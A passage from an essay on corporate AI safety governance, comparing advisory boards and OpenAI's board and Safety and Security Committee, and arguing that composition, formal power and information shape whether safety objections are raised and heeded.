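| Case | Members | Formal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Outsiders from several fields | Advice | Google closed the council before it met |
| Axon, 2019 | Outsiders | Advice | Axon followed the advice on face recognition |
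| Axon, 2022 | Outsiders | Advice | Axon announced school drones without asking |
| GPT-4 test, 2022 | People from Microsoft and OpenAI | Review before release | Microsoft ran the test without a review |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Three outsiders and three employees | Dismissing the chief executive | Altman returned after five days |
| Safety and Security Committee, to May 2026 | Directors who aren't employees | Delaying or stopping a release | Two formal delays, with no pushback |

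Composition doesn't explain the results, because similar bodies had different ones. Axon's board succeeded at some times and failed at others with the same kind of members. Outside directors at OpenAI lost in 2023 but later got their way on two delays.

Formal power doesn't explain everything either. OpenAI's 2023 board had more of it than the present committee and still lost, perhaps because it asked for more. A delay of a few weeks does some harm to staff and investors, but the loss of the chief executive threatened everything they owned in the company. A committee that can make modest demands early may therefore achieve more than a board whose only effective power is dismissal. The size of the demand may not explain the difference, though, because the committee also has the backing of an agreement with California's attorney general, which the earlier board lacked.

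It isn't fair to treat the joint safety board's failure as evidence against including employees just because the Safety and Security Committee's requests were successful. The joint board was required to review releases, but Microsoft bypassed it, so it never got the chance to object. The committee might not hear of a small foreign test today either. If OpenAI's committee had been unaware of the problems before the Hugging Face attack, it would have failed in much the same way, despite having very different members.

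Composition seems to matter most for whether a body objects at all. Altman's opponents needed a board on which he had fewer friends, and Google's staff cared a great deal about who sat on the council. A body's power affects whether its objection succeeds, and its information affects whether it has grounds to object. This interpretation is reasonable but tentative, because there are few cases and they involve different companies, decisions and years. None shows what the same body would have done with other members.

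### The successes that nobody sees

The public cases also overstate how often safety bodies fail. Suppose a committee raises 100 concerns in a year. Management quietly fixes 95, and the other five become public disputes that the committee loses. Someone who relied on news reports would count five failures and no successes.

Outsiders know about the committee's two formal delays because Musk sued Altman and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath. Without the trial, the committee might have appeared never to have stopped anything. OpenAI also reported in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment for o1, an earlier model, before its release. Outsiders can't tell from that report whether the members insisted on important changes or approved the assessment after a short discussion.

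Companies can distort the record in the other direction by publicizing decisions that make them look careful. OpenAI explained why it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company has less reason to announce that it overruled its safety staff's objections to a model. Employees who know about such a decision may be bound by confidentiality or afraid for their jobs.

Better records would help show how often safety bodies are overruled or heeded. OpenAI has to publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to disclose when the committee delayed a release or required changes, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The report could also give the number of times that members objected and management went ahead anyway. Readers would need the total number of objections too, because a count of zero could mean either that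 management heeded every objection or that members never objected.
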